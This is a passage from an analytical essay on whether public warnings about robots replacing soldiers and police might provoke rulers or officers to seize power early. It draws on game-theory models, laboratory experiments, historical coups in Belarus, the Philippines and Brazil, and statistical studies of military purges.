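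Full disclosure can also confirm people's fears. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which moved closer to war as it became more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. Similarly, if officers learned that their president was buying robots to replace them, their conflict with him would not be a misunderstanding that more information could resolve.

Dictators sometimes create institutions, such as legislatures and parties, that make them easier to watch. In *Institutions and Power-sharing in Dictatorships*, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that these institutions help a dictator share power with his allies by reducing the problems that secrecy causes, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Robotic enforcement would remove much of that threat, so a ruler who shares power through a party today might no longer need to.

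### Races between aspirants

A different danger arises when several people each hope to control the robots first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

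Armstrong and his coauthors compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

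In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak, so disaster becomes likely only when even the winner is weak. Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge in some races with low enmity, but it is usually more dangerous once capability matters much more than risk-taking.

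Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more mixed result for states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. Revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives them a reason to compete harder if they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, which could easily be true of a struggle to command a country's first robotic police force.

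For would-be autocrats, cutting corners could mean buying robots before anyone has checked whose orders they follow. But the model is only loosely comparable to publicity. People who hear a warning about the pre-automation window learn that a race may be coming, but not who is ahead. Forethought's proposal to let outsiders see who is using the most capable AI is closer to the bottom row of the table. The model gives some reason to worry about that proposal when rivals are hostile and evenly matched. But the model has no legislature or court that could use the information to stop a dangerous project, so it leaves out the main argument for the proposal.

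### Why defenders need to hear a warning together

Publicity also changes what defenders expect of each other. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials find it in their own interest to respect limits on their power when enough people would act together against a violation. Agreeing to act is difficult because a violation seldom affects everyone equally, and those who escape it may prefer to stay out of trouble. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, developed the idea that the rule of law depends on many people punishing violations together without a central authority to organize them.

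Suppose ten colonels would each refuse to hand control of armed robots to the head of state, but only if at least six of the others refused too. If a researcher convinced all ten of the danger in private briefings, none would know whether the others had heard about it or believed it, and all ten might comply. If the researcher presented the same facts on national television, each colonel would know that the other nine had probably been watching, so the broadcast would come close to creating common knowledge, unlike the briefings.

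This favors public warnings over private ones, even though a would-be autocrat is more likely to hear a public one. Private briefings also endanger the officers who receive them, because a ruler who discovers the briefings would know whom to purge.

The warning's content also matters, because a public warning without a specific rule to defend could alarm would-be autocrats and give defenders little to agree on. To coordinate, defenders need a rule whose violation they can all recognize. Ten colonels can all tell whether one person has sole command of the armed robots, but they might argue for months about whether power has become too concentrated.

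Better coordination would raise p1, the officers' present chance of success in Sudduth's model. If p1 rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while p2 stayed at 0.4, the most severe purge they would tolerate would fall from 1 to about 0.33, and the most the ruler would give up to carry it out would fall from 0.16 to 0.08. In that case, publicity would protect the officers. But if they also expected robots to reduce p2 to 0.1, a coup now would be worth 0.24 to them and waiting 0.08, so they would be more tempted to attempt one than before. The same broadcast can therefore help officers organize an unlawful coup as well as refuse an unlawful order.

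Boix and Svolik give shared beliefs less weight. In their theory, the threat of rebellion is credible because the dictator's allies have real opportunities to rebel, not because they have settled on a common signal. This is a reason not to expect too much from publicizing the pre-automation window, since colonels who agree with one another but command no troops can't stop anyone. During the window, however, colonels still command soldiers, so agreement is more useful to them then than it will be afterward.

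### People in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave roughly as these models predict. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a two-player game to test whether people attack out of fear alone. Either player can attack the other, but attacking gains them nothing except protection. Simunovic explains in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that attackers pay to protect their remaining assets, although staying passive is clearly the better way to maximize their earnings. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway, and they did so about as often when the opponent belonged to a different, arbitrarily assigned group.

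An attack harms the attacker a little and the victim more, so some people might also attack simply because they enjoy hurting an opponent. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a test of that explanation with 176 participants, in which people attacked members of other arbitrary groups out of fear but not out of spite.

The fear is hard to remove because even a small chance of being attacked can make it worthwhile to attack first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking costs $1, being attacked costs $10, and whoever attacks first is safe. Attacking is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of being attacked above 10 percent. A player who starts at 5 percent could easily pass that threshold after hearing something alarming about the opponent, who may be making the same calculation. This is a simplified version of the scramble for power that Hadshar worries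 about, and it supports the idea that two people can start a conflict neither of them wants. Real would-be autocrats also want power for its own sake, which should make them more willing to attack, but they depend on enforcers who may refuse, which should make them less willing.

Laboratory experiments on shifting power come closer to the situation before robots can replace soldiers and police. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had pairs of students divide a resource worth 1. One student proposed a division, and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection led to a lottery for the whole resource and reduced each student's payoff by 0.2. The proposer's probability of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round. The responder therefore had a better chance of winning by rejecting the first offer than by rejecting a later one, much as officers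 who expect robots have a better chance if they fight before the robots arrive.

Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. In some sessions it was 30 percent and in others 70 percent. The model, taken from Fearon, predicts that the responder will reject every first offer when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the chance of continuing, p₁ and p₂ are the proposer's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the cost of fighting to the responder. With a 70 percent chance of continuing, the left side is 0.19 and the right side 0.018, so responders should always fight. With a 30 percent chance, the left side is −0.09 and the right side 0.098, and they should accept an offer of 0.73.

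Each treatment had 36 students, who each played against 11 others and then did so again. The second time, responders rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). Among offers of 0.7 or more, the rates were 61 and 35 percent, a clearly significant difference. So people fought more when they expected to live with the shift in power, but the change was much smaller than the model predicts, which is a jump from no rejections at the equilibrium offer to rejection of every offer. Many students fought when the model predicted they would settle, and more than a third accepted offers it predicted they would reject.

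Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue to a second round. A confident public forecast that robots will arrive soon similarly makes it seem more likely that today's officers will have to live with them. The comparison isn't exact, since a longer game also made the prize more valuable.

Experience changed behavior too. The first time subjects played, rejection rates across all offers were almost the same in the two treatments, at 54 and 55 percent. Tingley then ran the version with the higher chance of continuing on students in a game theory class, some before and some after an introductory lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percent more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5 percent less likely to 25 percent more likely. This is probably the closest these experiments come to testing whether explaining a strategic situation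 makes people act early. The result weakly suggests that it does, but is too imprecise to rely on. The lecture also covered cooperation in repeated games rather than warning students about the danger of shifting power.

The students in Tingley's experiment earned an average of $17 or $24, depending on the treatment, for about an hour. Tingley leaves open whether such results carry over to political leaders, but sees no clear reason why leaders would respond in the opposite way. Leaders may have more practice with changes in power and so come closer to the model's predictions from the start. Tingley also notes that the students tended to be liberal, and that earlier research found more support for preventive war among conservatives. For both reasons, leaders might strike first more often than the students did.

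There are also reasons to expect the reverse. The students could not talk to their opponents or ask for advice, and after a bad decision they soon met a new partner. A president can consult ministers, test the loyalty of a regiment and put off the decision for a year, but if he tries to seize power and fails, he may go to prison or die. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Tingley's difference of 12 percentage points cannot replace the invented 1 percent in the earlier comparison, because every student could start a fight by rejecting an offer, while a would-be autocrat has to find people willing to carry out the seizure of power.

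## Rulers and officers who acted before a deadline

The students in Tingley's experiment could lose a few dollars by fighting at the wrong time. Rulers and officers have made the same kind of choice with their careers, and sometimes their lives, at stake. They feared an election, a term limit, a dismissal or the end of their unit, rather than robots. But historians can often date their plans and check whether a plan was older than the public warning about it. If it was, the warning may have changed only when the plan was carried out.

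### Attacks on weak opponents in Belarus

Alyaksandr Lukashenka, who became president of Belarus in 1994, repeatedly attacked opponents long before they could threaten him. In *Preempting Democracy* (2005), Vitali Silitski calls this policy preemption, also known as preemptive authoritarianism. Silitski, a Belarusian political scientist who had to leave his university post in Minsk after criticizing the government, contrasts Lukashenka with rulers who crack down only once an opponent becomes dangerous. A ruler who practices preemption attacks parties, newspapers and civic groups while they are still small, and breaks election rules even when he would probably win honestly.

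Lukashenka had reason to fear open elections, because he had won one as an outsider, with 80 percent of the runoff vote against the sitting prime minister. By early 1995 he controlled the state administration, the economy and the media. Observers recorded more than 2,000 violations in a November 1996 referendum that gave him the power to appoint election officials and constitutional judges. Three days later he replaced an independent parliament with one made up of his supporters.

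Two of Lukashenka's opponents disappeared in 1999. Yury Zacharanka had lost his job as interior minister after refusing to evict opposition deputies from parliament and to break a strike by force. Weeks before he vanished, he announced a new opposition group, the Union of Officers. Viktar Hanchar was popular but still far from being the opposition's undisputed leader. Prosecutors came to suspect a special police unit of being behind the disappearances. After the arrest of the unit's alleged commander in November 2000, Lukashenka ordered his release and fired the prosecutor-general and the head of the KGB, the security service.

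A month earlier, mass protests after a disputed election had brought down the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević. According to Silitski, this proved to Lukashenka that even a semblance of competitive elections could threaten an authoritarian regime. Lukashenka took precautions before his own election in September 2001, although he had little obvious reason to worry. His approval rating was between 33 and 41 percent, far above the support for all opposition candidates combined, and three quarters of voters were confident that he would win.

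- State media portrayed the Serbian revolution as an opposition attempt to steal an election.
- The authorities banned exit polls, which could have given protesters a rival result, and refused accreditation to more than 2,000 observers only days before the vote.
- Early voting, which Lukashenka had used to get around observers in 1996, supplied 17 percent of the ballots. Officials usually counted with their backs to the observers, who had to stay several meters from the table.
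- On election night the regime disabled the mobile-phone network and cut off opposition websites until Lukashenka had declared victory.

The official result gave him 75 percent. Independent polls later suggested that he would have won a clean election with about 56 percent. A few thousand people protested, and the protests ended within two days.

The opposition had studied Serbia too. It united behind a single centrist candidate and copied the Serbian campaign to mobilize voters, but Lukashenka controlled the police and the ballot boxes. In the abstract of a related CDDRL paper, *Contagion Deterred*, Silitski argues that autocrats in the region had mastered the techniques of democratic revolutions in order to stop them at their borders.

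Lukashenka's next deadline came from his own 1996 constitution, which barred him from running again after his second term ended in September 2006. Only a referendum could remove the limit, and he looked unlikely to win one. In April 2003 only 26 percent of voters intended to support him at the next election, and no independent poll in 2002 or 2003 found more than 35 percent in favor of lifting the limit.

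Lukashenka spent the next year and a half making a referendum safe to hold. He raised public-sector wages sharply, forced almost 100 civic organizations to close and introduced fines for unauthorized protest of up to $2,500, a year's income for an average family. From January 2004, state enterprises employed people on one-year contracts, so workers who refused to help falsify results could easily lose their jobs. In April he ordered the arrest of Mikhail Marynich, a former minister and one of the strongest potential challengers for 2006, who went to prison for allegedly stealing computers from his own organization. On September 7 Lukashenka announced that the referendum would take place on October 17, 2004, almost two years before the term limit would have applied. Officially, 79 percent of voters supported him. Gallup's exit poll put the figure at no more than 49 percent, but at most 5,000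 people protested.

Lukashenka's term limit was in his own constitution, so he didn't need a public debate to learn about it. Ukraine's Orange Revolution can't have prompted the referendum, because it began five weeks later. It did lead to further measures in Belarus, including a rule that lets the president decide when security forces may open fire. Georgia's 2003 revolution came early enough to have influenced him, but Silitski traces the attack on civic groups to the 2001 election, when it became clear that they could soon run nationwide campaigns.

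Milošević's fall probably explains less of Lukashenka's preparation for the 2001 election than it seems to. By October 2000, Lukashenka already had early voting, a court whose members he could appoint, and control of the election commission, and he would have had to get through the election anyway. The ban on exit polls and the election-night blackout look most like responses to Serbia. That is a modest effect, even though the overthrow of a fellow ruler must have alarmed him far more than a forecast about robots could.

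Preemption also had limits. In June 2020, Wilson (2020) argued in *Elections 2020 through the prism of Silitski's ideas* that Lukashenka's method was breaking down because challengers had emerged whom he had failed to stop in advance, including apparent defectors from the regime. Enormous protests followed that August's election. More than two decades of early moves had weakened his opponents, but he still depended on his police and soldiers, and he survived because they kept obeying him.

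### A martial law plan exposed in the Philippines

On September 13, 1972, Senator Benigno Aquino Jr. told the Philippine Senate about a top-secret military plan called Oplan Sagittarius. In the opening lines of the speech, which Philstar's *Martial Law* reprints, he said President Ferdinand Marcos had ordered a plan to put Manila and nearby areas under the control of the Constabulary, a militarized police force, perhaps as a prelude to martial law. Ten days later, Marcos announced martial law on television.

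Marcos had been preparing for martial law for almost three years when the speech appeared to make him hurry. *How Marcos Kept his Martial Law Plans a Secret* (Ariate and Reyes, 2021) traces the planning to December 1969, shortly after his reelection, when he asked Juan Ponce Enrile, then his justice secretary, to study his emergency powers. Early in 1970 he told Enrile to draft the documents. He also asked whether the United States would support him, and in January 1971 President Nixon told the US ambassador that he would back Marcos as long as Marcos was preserving the system rather than setting himself up as a military dictator.

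The plan was nearly complete by the summer of 1972. The Philippine government's account, reprinted in the Martial Law Chronicles Project's *The anniversary of the declaration of martial law is on September 23*, reports that in May Marcos had the military update its list of people to arrest. On August 1, he, Enrile and a few commanders discussed possible dates within the next two months. On September 7, six days before the speech, he spent the afternoon finishing the papers for a possible proclamation, according to his diary entry in the Philippine Diary Project's *Sept. 7, 1972* (1972).

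The speech may still have affected the date. On the day Aquino gave it, Marcos wrote that he and his advisers had set September 21 as the deadline. In an entry five days later, quoted in Rappler's *Martial law never again*, he recorded a meeting with his commanders at which they all agreed that "the earlier we do it, the better", because hostile media coverage might weaken their public support if they let it continue. If the entry is accurate, publicity had made waiting look worse, as the argument against speaking openly requires.

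But Marcos's diary is unreliable evidence. The historian Ambeth Ocampo, discussing the same entry in the Inquirer's *Prelude to martial law* (2012), warns that diaries are self-serving, and Marcos had a motive to blame the newspapers because he was about to close them. The commanders also had other reasons for choosing that week. A bomb had just gone off at the constitutional convention, and Enrile later said that Marcos was waiting for Congress to adjourn on September 22 so that it could not resist.

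Marcos considered seven lucky, and every date he discussed on August 1 ended in seven or was divisible by seven. The last such date within two months was September 28. If he would otherwise have kept to this timetable, Aquino's speech brought martial law forward by roughly a week at most. The speech might have mattered more if Marcos would otherwise have let the tentative dates pass, as he had let earlier opportunities pass. In early 1970, for example, General Rafael Ileto apparently talked him out of declaring martial law after students attacked the presidential palace.

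Marcos also had a publicly known deadline, since the constitution barred him from a third term and his second ended in 1973. The US government thought that martial law probably stemmed in part from his uncertainty about staying in power beyond that year, according to a document quoted in CANVAS's *US NSA takes note of Martial Law*. But the deadline had become less of a threat to him. In July 1972 the constitutional convention voted 160 to 118 for a parliamentary system, and Marcos noted in his diary, excerpted in the Inquirer's *Marcos diaries* (2013), that this opened the way for him to become prime minister. The American ambassador, Henry Byroade, also believed that a new constitution could keep him in power.

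Aquino's warning did little to help the defenders. He had taken his information to the US embassy the day before the speech, but Byroade reportedly did not believe him. When Byroade asked Marcos on September 14, the president said he would not declare martial law under present circumstances, according to the ambassador's cable, quoted in the Inquirer's *History unfolding in September 1972 US cable* (2017). Marcos then accused Aquino's Liberal Party of plotting with the Communists, using a distorted version of what Aquino had told Enrile in confidence.

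Marcos and his chief of staff could also easily deny the details of the warning. They called Sagittarius a contingency plan for dealing with Communist violence. According to Ariate and Reyes, a document with that name, found in the palace after Marcos fell in 1986, describes stages of military readiness and does not mention martial law. If this is the plan Aquino had heard about, he was right about what Marcos intended but had weak evidence for it.

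On September 12, Aquino told an American diplomat that he would support Marcos if the president took strong measures, including martial law, and that he was keeping open the option of leading a revolution in alliance with the Communists. The Inquirer's *What Ninoy told the US about Marcos* (2017) quotes the embassy's report of the conversation. A ruler who heard this would have had some reason to fear Aquino, who was warning against him, as a rival as well as a check on his power.

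Secrecy kept doubters in the armed forces from finding one another. Ariate and Reyes quote the writer Conrado de Quiros, who explained that the junior commanders in the plot kept quiet because they did not know their superiors were in it too. The superiors asked no questions for fear of looking disloyal. They all learned from Aquino's speech that a plan might exist, but the speech gave them no way to find out who else would refuse to carry it out.

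Soldiers arrested Aquino around midnight on September 22 and shut down the media. Some legislators from both parties later met in his cell to discuss calling a special session, but by then it was much too late. South Korea's legislators, by contrast, voted down martial law within hours of its declaration in 2024. Marcos formally lifted martial law in 1981 but kept the power to rule by decree.

### A coup brought forward in Brazil

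In 1937 Getúlio Vargas had been president of Brazil for seven years and could not legally run in the election due in January 1938. Levine writes in *Father of the Poor* that a coup was the only way Vargas could stay in office. Vargas and his military allies planned one for Monday, November 15, a public holiday, when few people would be at work to resist.

Gomes (1985), in *A campanha presidencial de Armando de Salles e o golpe de 37*, explains why Vargas's 1937 coup happened five days early. On November 8, Armando de Salles Oliveira, a former governor of São Paulo and one of the two main presidential candidates, appealed to the country's military chiefs. He described the obstacles to holding the election and called on the army and navy to guard the ballot boxes. Vargas carried out the coup on November 10.

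Two details in Dulles's *Vargas of Brazil* support this account. Vargas had written to his ambassador in Washington to warn him of a coup on the fifteenth. He also went to dinner at the Argentine embassy on the evening of the tenth, an invitation he had accepted before he knew the coup would take place that day. In a radio address a few hours before the dinner, he complained that a candidate's "frankly seditious" document had circulated in the barracks.

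On November 5 the *Correio da Manhã*, which supported the other main candidate, published reports announcing the coup, but Vargas apparently kept to his date. He changed it only after Salles addressed the officers. A likely reason is that Salles told people with guns what they should do about the coup, while the newspaper had only reported Vargas's plan. If the appeal had spread for another week, officers who disliked the coup might have learned how many others did too.

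Salles may have been acting on a private warning from the beginning. Vicente Ráo, Vargas's former justice minister, who was close to Salles, later said that Salles ran for president to try to prevent a dictatorship that he already knew was possible. Gomes argues that Salles's candidacy threatened everyone who wanted the political elite to negotiate the succession, because he refused to make way for a single agreed candidate. Salles may therefore have given those people a stronger reason to stop the election he was trying to make happen.

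The coup met little resistance. Police troops kept legislators out of Congress, and printers were already producing copies of a new constitution. Eighty legislators congratulated Vargas and only six sent protests, though more would have protested if the government had not confined Salles's supporters to their homes. Vargas sent Salles to a mining town under guard and ruled until 1945.

Publicity seems to have changed the date of the seizures in both the Philippines and Brazil, but by days rather than years, and both rulers were already planning to seize power when they were exposed. In the earlier worked comparison, seizures like these would add little or nothing to the harm of speaking openly. They suggest that a late warning can leave defenders with even fewer days to act, which is a reason to warn early.

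### Officers who expected to lose their posts

The officers in the robot version of Sudduth's model struck because they expected to become weaker. Sudduth mentions several real officers in this situation. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Amin did not need a public debate to see what was happening to his position. His dictatorship lasted until 1979 and killed a vast number of people.

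In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, tried to give no warning when he dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country and could not easily respond. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief. Within 17 hours of the announcement, they had taken over the main government buildings and arrested both the new chief and Sharif. Musharraf took power and held it until 2008. Sharif's secrecy kept the army from acting before the dismissal, but once it was announced, every officer knew at the same moment that he had to choose a side.

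Burkina Faso in 2015 is the closest parallel to soldiers learning publicly that a government wants to do without them. An uprising had driven out President Blaise Compaoré the year before, but his elite presidential guard remained. On September 14, a reform commission recommended disbanding it. Two days later, the guard detained the interim president and prime minister, and General Gilbert Diendéré, a longtime aide to Compaoré, took power. Crowds resisted, regular army units marched on the capital, and the interim president was back in office within a week. His government then disbanded the guard.

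The commission's recommendation may well have set off this coup, but the guard already knew it was in danger, having clashed with the interim government over its own future earlier that year. An election was also due on October 11, and the authorities had barred prominent allies of Compaoré from running. The coup's leaders gave that exclusion as a reason for acting.

In Turkey, part of the military attempted a coup on July 15, 2016, a few weeks before the annual council that decides on officers' promotions and retirements. Many people expected the council to remove officers linked to the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The government blamed Gülen for the coup attempt, but he denied ordering it. The plotters apparently began several hours earlier than planned because they feared the authorities had discovered them. The attempt failed overnight, and the government used the failure to dismiss huge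 numbers of soldiers and officials.

Officers in both failed coups may have been trying to protect their posts, but they lost them sooner than if they had waited. That should discourage others from trying, although the successful coups by Amin and Musharraf could encourage them.

These officers also faced much more specific threats than a forecast about robots. Someone was trying to remove a particular person or unit, usually within weeks. A colonel who reads that machines may replace soldiers in 5 or 30 years learns nothing about his own regiment. A published government schedule for replacing the palace guard with robots would be much closer to what happened in Burkina Faso.

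### Cases in which nobody moved

Historians write about Pakistan in 1999 because the army took over. If Musharraf had accepted his dismissal and retired quietly, few people outside Pakistan would remember it. Anyone who studies early moves by collecting famous coups will miss cases like that. They will find that a threat came before nearly every coup, but will learn almost nothing about how often threats lead to coups.

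Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments announce plans to disband 100 powerful military units, and 5 of those units then attempt a coup. Among 100 similar units that nobody threatened, 4 attempt one. The announcements would then have raised the risk by 1 percentage point. A historian who looked only at the 5 coup attempts in the first group would find an announcement before every one, although 95 percent of the announcements were not followed by an attempt. To see that the effect was this small, the historian would need records of all 200 units, including the 191 that did not attempt a coup.

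Some cases of inaction are on record, mostly mentioned in passing. Before the 2001 election in Belarus, Lukashenka hinted in public that he suspected his chief of staff and his prime minister, which warned both that they might lose their jobs. He fired them shortly after the vote, and Silitski reports no attempt by either man to strike first. Lukashenka also dismissed two heads of the KGB within about four years, again with no reported move against him. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting in 2013, which Sudduth cites as an open purge that succeeded.

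Newton Cavalcanti, a Brazilian general, commanded a major army garrison near Rio de Janeiro and sympathized with the Integralists, a fascist movement that had expected to share power after Vargas's coup. When Vargas decided to ban the movement instead, Cavalcanti did not use his troops. He accused the government of breaking its agreement and resigned, as Dulles recounts. Integralists attacked the presidential palace in May 1938, which a record ending in December 1937 would miss. Whether a case counts as one without an early move can therefore depend on how long a period the record covers.

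Rulers, too, have ignored publicity about their plans. Vargas did not change his date after the newspaper reports of November 5. On July 18, 1972, more than two months before martial law, Marcos wrote that everyone seemed to be wondering whether he would declare it. He neither hurried nor gave up the idea. Counting only Aquino's speech and Salles's appeal would overstate the danger of exposure, even in these two countries.

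Other missing cases would make publicity look safer than it is. Historians may never notice a ruler who reads a warning and quietly replaces three generals, and he is unlikely to record his reasons. Lukashenka's attacks on weak opponents became widely known partly because he made them so openly.

### Dates on the calendar and dates in the news

A ruler who already knows when his term ends doesn't learn the date from publicity, but publicity can still change what he expects other people to do before then.

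| Case | Deadline already known | What became public | Likely effect of publicity on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, 2001 | Election in September 2001 | Milošević's fall | Extra precautions before the election |
| Belarus, 2004 | Last term ending in September 2006 | Nothing new about the limit | None apparent |
| Philippines, 1972 | Last term ending in 1973 | Aquino's speech | Probably a week at most |
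| Brazil, 1937 | Election in January 1938 | Newspaper reports, then Salles's appeal | None from the reports; five days from the appeal |
| Uganda, 1971 | No fixed date | Nothing that Amin needed to be told | None apparent |
| Pakistan, 1999 | No fixed date | Musharraf's dismissal | Coup within hours |
| Burkina Faso, 2015 | Election on October 11 | Recommendation to disband the guard | Possibly the trigger |
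| Turkey, 2016 | Military council in August | Expected dismissals | Unclear |

All the rulers in the table faced a scheduled deadline, and publicity made little difference to them, or none that anyone can detect. They knew their own plans, so all they could learn from a warning was how many other people knew and might resist. The officers depended more on what others revealed, because someone else was deciding their future. A forecast may therefore provoke officers more than the head of state, as in the robot version of Sudduth's model.

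Unlike a term limit, the date when robots will be able to do the work of soldiers and police is not set by a constitution or electoral law. A confident public forecast could therefore give a deadline to a ruler who had never thought about one. None of these cases tests how a ruler responds to a deadline that comes from a forecast. Most of the dates that people did act on were fixed and no more than two years away, while informed forecasts of when robots will be able to do this work still differ by decades.

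## Statistical studies of purges, rival forces and coups

Researchers need records of uneventful years as well as famous coups to learn how often threatened rulers and officers do nothing. Political scientists have compiled several such records, mostly for dictatorships, covering purges, new security forces and coups. These records give a rough idea of when acting early helps a ruler or officer.

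Coups are rare. *Coups and regimes* cites data from the political scientists Powell and Thyne showing 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is about 4 percent a year, and roughly half succeeded.

### When rulers purge their officers

The model of purges described earlier predicts that rulers purge when their officers are weak but likely to recover. To test this, Sudduth searched news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and recorded each year in which a leader removed or demoted rivals in the armed forces or at the top of the security services. A removal counted only if the rival was popular with other officers, opposed the leader's policies or was suspected of plotting. Sudduth excluded removals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had resisted the leader's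 own coup. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

Nobody can observe the weakness of officers directly, so Sudduth looked for situations in which they were probably weak. One is the period just after a successful coup, when the new leader's armed support is plain to everyone. Leaders who took power in a coup were less likely than others to be overthrown in one, but only for about the first three years. They were also more likely to carry out purges for about the first six years. Leaders who took power in other ways faced a high risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least.

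In Sudan, for example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted his own coup, but other officers refused to join and forces loyal to Nimeiry defeated it. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira dismissed his military chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly led a rebellion against him.

Sudduth also estimated each leader's yearly risk of losing power in a coup, from factors such as economic growth, the military budget and time in office, and compared it with the usual risk in that country. Leaders purged more often when the risk was below normal, and they removed more senior officers. By these estimates, a risk 1 percentage point below normal raises the odds of a purge by about 10 percent, which would take a leader's chance of purging in a given year from 10 percent to about 11 percent.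 The effect is modest, since a percentage point is a large change in the risk of something as rare as a coup.

One objection is that people who seize power by force may be more aggressive. Sudduth replies that an aggressive temperament would not wear off after six years. A harder problem is that Sudduth had to leave out ten countries, including Belarus and North Korea, for lack of data, so the results don't cover Lukashenka or the Kim family.

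*Purging Militaries* extends these data to 1,007 purges, covering 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries from 1965 to 2005. It counts removals for any reason, including incompetence, and lists the reasons so that researchers can choose which to study. Under this broader definition, the average chance that an autocracy had at least one purge in a given year ranged from 18 percent in Latin America to 26 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge, meaning one in which they arrested, jailed or killed officers.

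At these rates, about 10 of 40 autocracies would purge officers in an ordinary year. If a widely read article about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police appeared in January, several purges would follow by December even if no ruler had heard of it. Purges after publication would therefore not, by themselves, show that publicity had provoked a ruler.

Both datasets rely on news reports, which probably catch most dramatic purges. *Purging Militaries* points out that dictators have a reason to publicize purges, because they want to frighten other officers. Reporters could more easily miss a quiet replacement of a few generals.

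### Whether purges lead to coups

Sudduth's results concern when rulers choose to purge, but even a well-timed purge can hurt the ruler later. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied whether purges affect the risk of a coup, using records of 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, a period with 134 successful coups. They controlled for economic growth, protests, earlier coups and the size and funding of the army. Purges were associated with a higher risk of a coup, and the risk rose with the number of purges.

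The timing of the coups makes this finding easier to reconcile with Sudduth's. Purges did not significantly predict a coup in the following year, although the result came close to the most lenient standard of significance. They did predict coups two and three years later. Suppose a general seizes power in 2001, purges his rivals in 2002 while nobody dares to resist, and falls to a coup in 2004. Sudduth's theory explains the timing of the purge, while Bove and Rivera's explains the coup. They argue that violence against insiders makes the survivors fear they will be next, so plotting begins to look safer than staying loyal.

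The two studies also count different things. Bove and Rivera take their figures from a data archive based on *New York Times* reports. The archive includes only jailings and executions, and it mixes victims inside the regime with opponents outside it. Jailing the leaders of a banned party would therefore add to the count even if no officer was purged. Bove and Rivera acknowledge this and say they knew of no better measure. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rulers with dangerous officers have more reason to purge them and would face more coups anyway. Looking at purges from earlier years ensures that the purge came before the coup, but it can't show that the ruler would have been safer without the purge.

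Elected legislatures made a bigger difference than purges. The risk of a coup was almost seven times as high in autocracies without an elected legislature. Bove and Rivera measured how well their model separated years with coups from years without them, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.849. Removing the data on legislatures lowered the score to 0.777, and removing the data on purges as well lowered it to 0.754. Dictators who can risk holding legislative elections may be safer to begin with, but the result still suggests that a ruler who closes a legislature to consolidate power early could lose a useful way of keeping his allies content.

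Other research does not settle the dispute. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite early evidence that purges help dictators stay in office longer. They also contrast Sudduth's finding with Londregan and Poole's older finding that a successful coup makes another more likely for up to six years. Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that plotters struck either immediately after a change of power or when a ruler had been in office so long that he had become a lame duck. This fits Sudduth's results for leaders who took power without a coup, but is harder to reconcile with the early safety of those who took it by force.

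In their own study, Goldring and Matthews followed 289 individual members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all in regimes that began with a coup. The new dictators purged civilians more often than they purged people who commanded soldiers or police. Among those commanders, the ones who had played a leading part in the original coup were the most likely to be purged. After the 1968 coup in Iraq, for instance, President al-Bakr removed the two generals who had been his main partners in it.

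Goldring and Matthews argue that commanders are relatively safe because a dictator needs them against popular revolts and foreign enemies, so removing them weakens his defenses. If robots could do this work, removing commanders would weaken him less, and officers would lose some of the protection that civilians in these regimes never had. But purging commanders before the robots are ready would weaken his defenses as much as it does now, so he has a reason to wait. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about what happens to officers once robots can replace soldiers than about purges before then.

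### What happens when a ruler builds a rival force

Many rulers try to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means building a second armed force to check the regular army. This force may be a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. A robotic security force outside the army's command would be a new example, so research on counterbalancing is probably the closest statistical evidence on how officers would react to one.

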